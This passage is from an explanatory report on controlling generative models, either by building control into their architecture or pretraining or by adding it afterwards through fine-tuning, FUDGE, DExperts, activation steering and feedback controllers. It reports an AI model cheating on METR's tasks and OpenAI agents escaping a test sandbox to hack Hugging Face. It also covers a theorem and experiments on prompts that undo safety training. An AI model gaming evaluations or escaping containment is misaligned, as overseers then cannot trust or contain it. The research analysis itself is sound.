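# Building control into generative models or adding it afterwards by steering: the arguments and the comparative evidence

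## What does it mean to control a generative model?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. Controlled generation is the task of getting such a model to produce outputs with a chosen property, for example reviews that are favourable or proteins that survive heat. A control signal is whatever a user or developer sets to obtain that property, such as an instruction, a tag, a number or a vector. Developers can build control in when they design and first train a model, or they can train the model without regard to control and steer it afterwards.

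### How generative models produce their output

Language models work on tokens. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines a token as a word or part of a word. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sequence x, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is therefore a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

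The upright bar means "given". Suppose a model opens with "The" with probability 0.1, follows it with "cat" with probability 0.02, and follows "The cat" with "sat" with probability 0.05. The probability of "The cat sat" is the product of these, 0.0001. The full calculation includes one more factor, for the special token that ends the text. According to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), virtually all language models in production are autoregressive.

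A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps. During training, a fixed procedure gradually corrupts real examples until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse this corruption, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. For text, the noise is often blanked-out positions, which the model fills in several at a time.

Diffusion first became the standard method for images, but Google, Nvidia and the company Inception have all released diffusion language models, which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) surveys. The paper also explains that diffusion is a way of training a network and sampling from it, and does not determine the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections through which the computation runs. A transformer, for example, can be used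 in either an autoregressive model or a diffusion model. This matters for any argument about where control fails, because the architecture is separate from the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, such as accuracy in predicting the next token.

Training usually has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large and varied corpus. Post-training is shorter and shapes the model's behaviour, typically with example answers to instructions and then with a reward for answers that people prefer. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, Türkoğlu gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation for pretraining, against 4.9 for training on example answers and 60 for the preference stage that turned it into InstructGPT. Post-training therefore used less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining. Kuleshov and colleagues note that developers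 have since moved more of their computation into post-training, so the ratio is not fixed.

### The target distribution

Left to itself, a model samples from p(x), the distribution over everything it can produce. Someone who wants the attribute a needs samples from p(x | a), the distribution over outputs that have it. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used Bayes' rule to state this goal for text:

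p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities, one has to rescale the products to add up to one. The factor p(x) is the model's estimate of how plausible the output x is. The factor p(a | x) is the probability that x has the attribute a, which a trained classifier often estimates.

For example, a user might want a favourable review from a model that writes restaurant reviews. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the model can produce only three sentences, and we invent their probabilities.

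| Sentence | How often the model writes it | Chance that it counts as favourable | Product | Share after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 3% |
| The soup was fine. | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 66% |
| The soup was wonderful. | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 31% |

With control, the model almost never describes the soup as cold. "Fine" is still more likely than "wonderful" because the model writes it four times as often without control. This is the effect of p(x), which favours text the model would normally write. It is useful because a classifier might give the highest score to "wonderful wonderful wonderful", but the model would almost never write that, so the product of p(x) and the classifier's score stays near zero.

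A user who finds "fine" too lukewarm can strengthen the control by raising p(a | x) to a power. With a power of 3, "wonderful" rises to 63 per cent and "fine" drops to 37. A power of zero gives back the original model. As the power grows, plausibility counts for less and quality starts to fall. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a search for molecules that bind to a target, where too little pressure yields natural-looking molecules that do not bind, and too much yields unnatural-looking ones that no chemist could synthesise.

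The products in the table add up to 0.305, which is the probability that the uncontrolled model writes a favourable review. For real text, the same sum runs over every possible string. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing this sum exactly is generally intractable, and so is sampling exactly from the target. To weight the next token correctly, an autoregressive model would need to know how likely each unfinished text is to end up with the attribute. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with length, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) explains, so practical methods use approximations.

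Developers can train a network on text labeled with the attribute a, so that it learns p(x | a) directly. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from 2019, learned more than 50 control codes this way, but the codes had to be fixed before training. Developers can also leave p(x) as it is and add p(a | x) later. Dathathri and colleagues did this by attaching classifiers with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute to an already trained model with 345 million parameters.

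One limit of reweighting is easiest to see in biology. Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz (2025) observe in *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* that models trained on natural proteins assign negligible probability to some of the properties engineers most want, such as extreme heat stability, because evolution rarely produced them. If p(x) is close to zero for every protein with the property, multiplying by p(a | x) will seldom produce one. Further training can change p(x) itself, but it needs suitable examples or a reliable score.

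### Where control can enter

There are six points at which a control signal can take hold, listed here from the earliest decision about a model to the last.

1. The architecture. A designer can give the network a separate input for control. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a language model in which one component processes the control signal and another generates the text. The text generator draws on the control component, and no connection runs the other way.
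2. Pretraining data and labels. Developers can attach labels to the training examples and later set the labels by hand. Several protein models learned in this way from tags for the type of enzyme or the organism of origin.
3. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset or against a reward. Most post-training consists of it.
4. Activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it runs. Adding a suitable vector to them changes the output without changing the model's weights.
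5. Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into actual tokens. The temperature setting, which makes sampling more or less random, acts here, and so do classifiers that favour some tokens over others.
6. The prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies before the model generates.

From here on, "built-in control" means control that needs a different architecture or different pretraining, such as pretraining with labels. "Added control" means control that can be applied to a model after pretraining, which includes fine-tuning, activation steering, decoding methods and prompts.

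Other papers divide the methods differently. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that act during training from methods that act during generation, which puts fine-tuning in the training group. Stocco and colleagues classify methods by whether they change the model's weights, which groups a tag learned in pretraining with ordinary prompting, because the weights stay fixed when a user sets the tag. Both divisions are sensible for a survey of techniques, but neither suits the question in this report, because the disagreement is over whether a model that nobody designed for control can be controlled later, and fine-tuning is one of the main ways of trying.

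Some methods are hard to classify as built-in or added control. Classifier-free guidance, common in image generators, looks like added control because it lets a user set the strength of control during sampling. It combines predictions made with and without the control signal. In practice a single network makes both, which it can do because its developers randomly dropped the signal during training. Midtraining is also hard to classify. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which developers mix specialised data with general text. Castillo and colleagues mention a system that adds new layers for the developer's instructions to a pretrained model while leaving the old weights frozen. By the rule above, this is added control, although it changes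 the architecture.

A user types the protein tags much as one types a prompt, but the model learned their meaning in pretraining. We can therefore infer little from the interface about when the control was trained into the model.

### Four yardsticks

An output is reachable if some control signal can make the model produce it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems. The reachable set from a given opening contains every output value that some sequence of inputs can produce. A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. Because that standard is hard to meet, the paper also defines a version that tolerates a share of failures. In its example, a conversation starts from one of four openings and the user asks for a sentence of one to ten words. If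 2, 3, 5 and 8 words are the only lengths the model can produce from at least three of the four openings, those lengths are its controllable set at a tolerance of 25 per cent.

Failing to find an input that produces a given output does not prove that none exists, so Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many inputs a tester needs to sample. With ten possible lengths, 104 inputs are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the tester has seen every length that has at least a 5 per cent chance of occurring. This guarantee covers only the kind of input the tester chose to sample, and a cleverer prompt may still produce lengths that the sample missed.

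A model that can produce a certain amount of a property may not produce that amount when a user asks for it. Calibration is the match between the amount requested and the amount that appears. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration in rewriting tasks by scoring each text from 0 to 1 on attributes such as formality and length. Suppose a text has a formality of 0.2 and a user asks for 0.6. If the rewritten text scores 0.5, it falls 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Overshooting counts as an error in the same way.

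Control can also reduce the quality of the output. The same rewrite may also have grown longer, for example from 0.5 to 0.8 on the length scale, without being asked to. Chang and colleagues call such changes side effects and express them as a proportion of the total movement, here about 0.71. The text may also become clumsy or repetitive. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) therefore scores control, fluency and diversity separately, and averages three classifiers to judge whether the attribute is present. It put 12 techniques through the same tests, and most results were worse than originally reported. Success rates from different papers, each with its own data and classifier, are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods.

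Robustness is how much of a control's effect remains when other input works against it. That input may come from an attacker or from a long conversation that drifts away from its instructions. Castillo and colleagues test robustness by appending text designed to undo the control and measuring how much of the effect is left. If a judge rates the presence of a wanted theme at 1.5 out of 2 before the attack and 0.75 after it, the control has kept half its effect. They count an attack as successful only if the reply remains usable, since an attacker who reduces the model to gibberish has not redirected it. A weak method can keep a high percentage of a small effect, so the score after the attack matters as well.

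Castillo and colleagues argue that control fails under pressure because developers add it to a model that pretraining optimised for something else. They argue for building it in from the start. Wang and colleagues prefer methods that control a finished model while it generates, because these need no retraining and transfer between models.

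## Do control failures have a root cause in how models are built?

Castillo and colleagues are among the researchers who think language models are hard to control because of how developers build them, but these researchers disagree about what is wrong. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, blames the generation of text one token at a time. Castillo and colleagues blame the use of a single input for both instructions and data, and the fact that developers turn to control late in training. Other proposed causes are the difficulty of calculating the target distribution and the mixing of concepts inside a network. Each explanation implies a different fix, and an experiment that supports one may not test the others.

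### Compounding errors

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk a year later, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that large language models rely on fine-tuning for both control and safety.

His best-known argument starts from a tree that branches at every token. Each possible answer is a path through the tree, and the correct answers occupy a small part of it. Suppose each new token has a probability e of leaving that part, and a path that leaves never comes back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

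P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are not controllable and that only a major redesign can fix them. The formula gives these results:

| Errors per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Reliability falls sharply along each row as the answer gets longer, but it recovers down each column because cutting the error rate tenfold allows an answer about ten times as long at the same reliability. The formula therefore rules out long correct answers only if the error rate cannot keep falling, and LeCun's slides give no value for e.

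The assumption that a path never returns after an error suits some kinds of control better than others. An assistant that must keep a password secret cannot undo a disclosure. If the risk of disclosure were 1 in 10,000 per token, about 5 per cent of its 500-token replies would reveal the password. But a reply can still sound formal overall after one casual phrase, and a model that notices a mistake in its arithmetic can correct it.

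It is also doubtful that all tokens have the same error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the many that grammar and context almost determine. Suppose 90 tokens in a text of 1,000 are key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the rest are always right. The whole text is then correct about 40 per cent of the time, against 0.004 per cent if every token had that error rate. The chance that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially with length if key tokens make up a constant share of the text. It falls more slowly than that only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues propose as a hypothesis but have not measured.

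Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers replaced more of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones, the models were less accurate at turn 100. Errors made further errors more likely, so reliability can fall faster than LeCun's formula implies. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that earlier steps modestly affect later error rates.

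Results differed for Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning (training against a reward). Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which involves a change to generating one token at a time. The reward may have made the models less likely to continue whatever pattern the text contains. The software also deletes old reasoning between turns, which may weaken the influence of earlier mistakes.

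### What longer tasks show

By 2026, language-model agents were completing tasks far longer than this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at it half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

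METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the time horizon of an agent running GPT-5. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with an even chance on every attempt would succeed all six times on only 1 task in 64. Most of the variation in success therefore comes from differences between tasks, whereas a constant error rate per step would make the agent about equally likely to fail on tasks of similar length.

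These results are strong evidence against the claim that autoregressive models cannot produce long correct work. They are weaker evidence about control. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. An agent can work towards a high score for a long time without respecting the limits its users set, and a formula for how errors accumulate does not describe that kind of failure.

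*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes an autoregressive model's inability to undo an early mistake as a structural weakness. But it proposes to address this with reinforcement learning, which changes the training and leaves the model generating one token at a time.

### LeCun's objective-driven alternative

LeCun's own remedy is to replace how the system chooses its actions. A perception module first estimates the current state of the world. A network called a world model then predicts where an imagined sequence of actions would lead. A task objective measures how far that outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives penalize unsafe states at any point along the way. Before acting, the system searches for the sequence that minimizes the total of these objectives.

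Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup, and each route carries penalties, with numbers invented for illustration. The short route has a task penalty of 2 but passes close to a child, which adds a guardrail penalty of 10. The long route has a task penalty of 5 and no guardrail penalty. The robot takes the long route because its total penalty is 5, compared with 12 for the short route. A user can change the robot's goal without changing the guardrails, which LeCun describes as immutable.

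The case for planning is strongest when actions have irreversible consequences. In a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun warned that almost no current agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. But a guardrail works only as well as the predictions behind it. If the world model does not predict that a child will step into the robot's path, the guardrail does not penalize the plan. According to an abstract reproduced on Language Log, V-JEPA 2, a world model from LeCun's former employer, Meta, enabled robot arms to pick up and place objects by planning towards a goal image. This is evidence that such systems can reach goals, but whether guardrails hold under pressure is still an open question.

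LeCun's alternative also has more in common with added control than the slogan suggests. In his slides, LeCun compares costs to negative log probabilities, so adding a guardrail cost is like multiplying by p(a | x) in the restaurant example, where a classifier raised the share of favourable reviews. His proposal differs in that the system scores the predicted consequences of a whole plan before it commits to any part of it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun concedes that some language-model systems already do a "very primitive" version of this search when they generate many candidate answers and pick the best.

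In the same conversation he gives a reason to distrust fine-tuning that does not depend on compounding errors. Developers can train a model on common questions, but the possible questions are endless, and the model may fail on an unusual wording of a question it seemed able to answer. This argument about the coverage of training data applies equally to labels that developers attach during pretraining, unless what the model learns from them carries over to unlabeled cases.

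LeCun attributes at least one control failure to poor oversight and containment rather than to the model's architecture. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, and said that the agents had done what people asked of them. By his account, better containment would have prevented this failure without any redesign of the model. He could still consistently hold that language models are unsafe by nature and need good containment.

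### One input for instructions and data

An ordinary language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has to read as one stream of tokens. Castillo and colleagues use a simplified case to show why this matters. Suppose the training text comes from several sources, and the model has to infer from the context which source it is continuing. Its prediction is then an average over the possible sources f:

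p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

Σ means we add up the products for all the sources. The last factor in each product is the probability the model assigns to that source, and it acts as a weight.

Suppose the source of a text is either an encyclopedia or a web forum. At a certain point in the text, the probability that the next word is slang is 0.30 if the source is the forum and 0.01 if it is the encyclopedia. If the model's belief that the source is the forum is 0.05, the probability of slang is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.02. If that belief rises to 0.90, the probability rises to about 0.27. When a developer fixes the source as the encyclopedia, the belief no longer affects the probability, which stays at 0.01.

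Very little text can move the belief that far. A belief of 0.05 in the forum means odds of 1 to 19. A slang word is 30 times as likely on the forum, so one such word raises the odds to 30 to 19, which is a belief of 0.61. A second raises it to 0.98, assuming that slang words occur independently within each source. The belief therefore "belongs to whoever writes the context", as Castillo and colleagues put it, since anyone who can add two such words can undo the model's initial presumption.

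Fixing the source removes only one of the two ways that context affects the output. Context still affects p(next token | context, f), the prediction for a known source. An encyclopedia article about internet slang will contain plenty of slang, so a few quoted forum posts may raise the figure of 0.01 to 0.20 even though the source has not changed. A hostile user can try to exploit this. Context also affects the model's belief about the source again whenever nobody sets the control, because the model that Castillo and colleagues built then predicts its own control signals from the text so far.

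The equation is a rule of probability and holds for any model of mixed text. How easily the belief shifts in a real model depends on training, and developers can train a model to give system instructions priority over whatever follows them. Castillo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since current practice leaves control to roughly the last 1 per cent of training tokens or to interventions after training. They therefore see both an architectural fault, because control signals share an input with other text, and a timing fault, because control is added too late. The first can occur without the second, as in CTRL, the language model that learned control codes in pretraining but received them through the same input as its text.

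### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea of a mixture from sources to behaviour. They describe a model's output as a blend of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, and they score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. Their main theorem needs three assumptions:

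- The ill-behaved component has some weight in the blend, however small.
- Its average score stays below a fixed negative value whatever the prompt.
- Its text remains statistically distinguishable from that of the well-behaved component, by at least a minimum amount per sentence on average.

Under these assumptions, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component. As in the slang example, each sentence typical of bad behaviour shifts weight towards the component that produces it. The prompt length sufficient to guarantee this grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity, so making the component a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to that length.

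Wolf and colleagues extended the result to two common defences. If a developer puts a protective instruction at the start, the prompt that guarantees misbehaviour must be longer, in proportion to the length of the instruction. If the system generates several answers and returns the best-behaved one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. Under the theorem's assumptions, a long enough prompt still defeats either defence.

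The theorem is weaker as a description of real attacks. Its proof draws the prompt from the ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from an actual model. Wolf and colleagues therefore substituted a version fine-tuned to misbehave in their experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained open model. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated over a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts, but this does not establish that real models divide neatly into such components. The scores also apply to single sentences, while much harmful behaviour shows only over a longer exchange.

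Advocates of built-in control can also cite the paper's finding that, on the behaviours tested, the good and bad components were about five times as distinguishable in the chat model as in the pretrained model it came from. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

The theorem does not depend on when developers introduced control or on whether the model generates one token at a time, so it also applies to a model pretrained with labels if that model meets the assumptions. The theorem does not cover control that removes the unwanted behaviour altogether or that works in a way the prompt cannot reweight. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that act while the model runs, such as editing its activations, which is a form of added control.

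### Intractable sums, entangled concepts and whole systems

There are two other explanations for why added control is unreliable. One is that exact conditioning is intractable, so practical methods only approximate it. The other is that a network represents many concepts in overlapping patterns of activation, so an edit that strengthens one concept also disturbs others.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, extend the demand for control by design to whole agent systems, arguing that people should be able to stop or override them at any time. Their experiment tests only existing safeguards and includes no system with built-in control.

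### The case against building control in

Developers cannot foresee every property that users will want to control. A company might label its training text by topic and politeness, then later want to set how readily the model admits uncertainty. It can request this in a prompt immediately, but adding a pretraining label means pretraining the model again. Castillo and colleagues call this problem "pre-committing". They reduce it by using a vocabulary of 844 control units, which they derived from features inside another language model and can combine to describe many targets. However, this vocabulary is still fixed before training starts.

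The computation required also favors adding control after pretraining. When pretraining takes most of the computation, as it did for GPT-3, a developer can make many attempts at fine-tuning with the computation needed for one new pretraining run. A built-in method therefore justifies a second pretraining run only if it works markedly better or lasts through many later changes.

Added control may also be closer to its limit than critics suppose. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best possible trade-off between raising reward and staying close to the original model. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, comes close to that optimum. A developer who cares about typical use therefore has little to gain from a cleverer way of adjusting the same model towards the same reward. This does not contradict Wolf and colleagues'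 theorem, which concerns the worst prompt an attacker could choose rather than average reward.

The most direct objection is that behaviour can change a great deal while the architecture stays the same. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add a handful of numbers in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. These tests measured reliability on a task, and obedience under pressure could differ. Still, an explanation that blames the architecture has to account for gains this large from training and from extra computation before the answer. Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3-Next, whose design departs from the standard transformer, outperformed larger models with standard attention, which hints that architecture does matter.

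### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations can be true, since a shared input and late training may weaken control in the same model. But they lead to different expectations about what will improve control.

| Proposed cause | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one token at a time | Control weakens as outputs get longer, and more training barely helps. Models that plan or revise whole outputs do better. | Autoregressive models keep to a constraint over ever longer outputs after a change in training alone. |
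| One input for instructions and data | Control weakens as opposing text builds up. The same signal holds better through a separate channel when training is otherwise equal. | A model that reads the signal as ordinary text holds just as well after equal training. |
| Intractable conditioning | Outputs miss the target distribution even when nobody is attacking. Exact calculation, where a model allows it, comes closer. | Exact calculation brings no improvement. |
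| Entangled concepts | Steering one property changes others. Networks with separate concepts show fewer side effects for the same amount of control. | Separating the concepts leaves the side effects as they were. |
| Training | New data, labels, rewards or timing improve control in an unchanged architecture. | Control stays weak under every kind of training and improves only with a new architecture. |

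The shared input and the training are the hardest pair of causes to separate, because a model with a separate control channel must also learn in training what the signals mean. If it outperforms an ordinary model, the cause could be either the channel or the labelled training. A fair comparison therefore needs a third model that receives the same labels throughout pretraining, but as part of its text input.

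## How is control added to a finished model?

Any test of built-in control has to compare it with one of the many methods that add control afterwards. Prompting needs only text, while the other methods each need extra material, such as a trained classifier, a set of contrasting examples or a reward.

### Reweighting the next token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a small classifier to estimate how likely each unfinished text is to end up with the attribute a. By Bayes' rule,

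p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ)

The language model supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein took complete texts labelled for the attribute, cut each one off at every position, and gave every fragment the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the complete text will have the attribute, rather than whether the fragment already does.

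Suppose a translation model has written "Do you" and the user wants formal English. With three possible next words and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Language model | Chance that the text ends up formal | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 36% |
| prefer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 41% |
| require | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 23% |

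The system samples a word from the last column, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the classifier makes predictions about the finished text, it can influence word choice several words before a requirement has to be met. In one test, the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear".

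FUDGE needs access only to the language model's output probabilities, so one classifier works with any model that divides text into the same tokens. Users can also combine attributes by multiplying the predictions of several classifiers, if the attributes are independent given the text so far. For the couplets, Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that the text will have the attribute, because the classifier only estimates the second factor and, to save computation, scores only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

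Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two further language models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite one. A language model gives each possible token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

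softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × (p⁺(token) / p⁻(token))^α

The number α sets the strength of control. If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.03 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, the ratio is 3. Liu and colleagues set α to 2 to reduce toxicity, which would multiply this word's weight by nine before rescaling.

Liu and colleagues trained both the expert and the anti-expert on online comments, so both also learned the style of comment sections. Dividing the expert's probability for a word by the anti-expert's cancels much of this shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity. If the two models perfectly described the original model's text with and without the attribute, this ratio would be the factor by which a new word changes the odds that the finished text has the attribute. In that sense DExperts also estimates a word's effect on the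 finished text, although nobody explicitly trained it to do so.

The experts can be much smaller than the model they steer, and an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments had a clear effect. But the system has to run three models for every token it generates. Classifier-free guidance relies on a similar contrast.

### Checking and revising drafts

A system can also leave the probabilities unchanged, generate a complete text, check it, and try again if the text fails. This takes a little over three attempts on average in the restaurant example, where about 3 in 10 uncontrolled reviews were favourable, but a million for a property that appears in one text in a million. For such rare properties, revising a draft that almost succeeds takes much less computation than starting again.

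*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to produce English reading passages of a set length and difficulty. The language model only writes and edits. Ordinary program code measures each draft and decides whether to accept it, so the same draft always gets the same verdict, unlike when a language model judges its own work.

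The code measures difficulty as the average of four standard readability formulas, each of which gives a US school grade. Suppose the target band is grades 10 to 12, which has a centre of 11 and a half-width of 1. A first draft at grade 14 is 3 half-widths from the centre. The controller then prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or both. If the edited version scores 12.5, the distance has fallen to 1.5 half-widths, and the controller keeps the edit as long as it passes a content check. The loop stops once the text is within the band, or after five rounds.

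The content check exists because the easiest way to simplify a passage is to delete the difficult parts. It measures the shares of the original's names, numbers and keywords that remain, weighted 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 respectively. The pass mark is usually 0.72, but 0.85 for some edits. The usual mark is fairly lenient about numbers, because an edit that keeps every name and keyword but only one number in four scores 0.74. The check doesn't detect altered content, so a sentence that now states the opposite can pass if it keeps the same names and numbers.

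Zhou and colleagues point out that their controller optimises the same readability formula they use to measure success. The loop therefore shows control over the formula, but doesn't establish whether readers find the passages easier. This kind of loop is most useful when code can directly measure the desired property, such as a word limit.

### Adding a vector to the activations

A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Activation steering adds one more vector during this process. The most common method computes the added vector by subtracting one average of activations from another, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear version of it.

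They start from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of an answer that shows the behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers run the model on both and record the activations h at the answer letter in a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N pairs:

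v = (1/N) × Σ (h with the behaviour − h without it)

Both prompts contain the same question, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of the information about it. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise. If the activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, the steering vector would be (2, 0).

The software adds m × v to h at every token after the user's prompt. The multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, a Llama 2 model steered with a flattery vector called it a great idea at a multiplier of 2 and declined to recommend the diet at −2.

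The choice of layer matters a good deal. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model. They also had to limit the multiplier because large values made the text worse.

### Feedback and guarantees

A fixed vector is applied at the same strength whether or not the reply already has the wanted property. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) instead measures each activation and corrects it only if it falls outside set limits. Cheng and Amo Alonso reserve the word "control" for methods that guarantee a result within set limits, and call the rest "steering".

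The measuring device is a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates an attribute from the activations of one layer. For toxicity, it multiplies the activation vector x by a vector of learned weights W and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function σ. The method then looks for the smallest correction θ that brings this probability down to a limit p. When the probability is above p, the answer is

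θ = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − W·x) / ‖W‖² × W

and otherwise θ is zero. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

If W = (3, 4) and x = (2, −1), then W·x is 2 and the probe's estimated probability of toxicity is σ(2), or about 0.88. With a limit of 0.5, the logarithm is 0 and the correction is −2/25 × (3, 4), or (−0.24, −0.32). The corrected activation is (1.76, −1.32), for which W·x is 0 and the probability is 0.5. An activation whose probability was already below the limit would stay unchanged.

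Cheng and Amo Alonso originally posed the problem as finding the smallest correction for all layers together, but the layers are too nonlinear for a direct solution. They therefore solve it for each layer separately, so each correction is the smallest for its own layer but may not be the smallest for the network as a whole.

The method guarantees that the probe's score stays within the limits at every layer it controls, but it does not guarantee what the text will mean. The network still turns the corrected activations into words, and those words can be toxic if the probe misses some of the ways the model represents toxicity. The probe was also trained on the last token of complete texts, but during generation it scores unfinished ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat the effect on the output as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. They note that a guarantee about the text itself would require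 rigid assumptions.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies a different tool, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use to regulate machinery. If a heater's output, for example, is proportional to the gap between the actual and desired temperature, the room settles slightly too cold, because a small gap produces just enough heat to balance the losses. Adding an integral term, which accumulates past gaps, raises the output until the gap closes. This can overshoot, so a derivative term reduces the output when the gap is shrinking quickly.

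In PID Steering the layers of the network take the place of time. The error r(k) is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts at layer k. Ordinary difference-of-means steering uses only the proportional term, and PID Steering uses all three:

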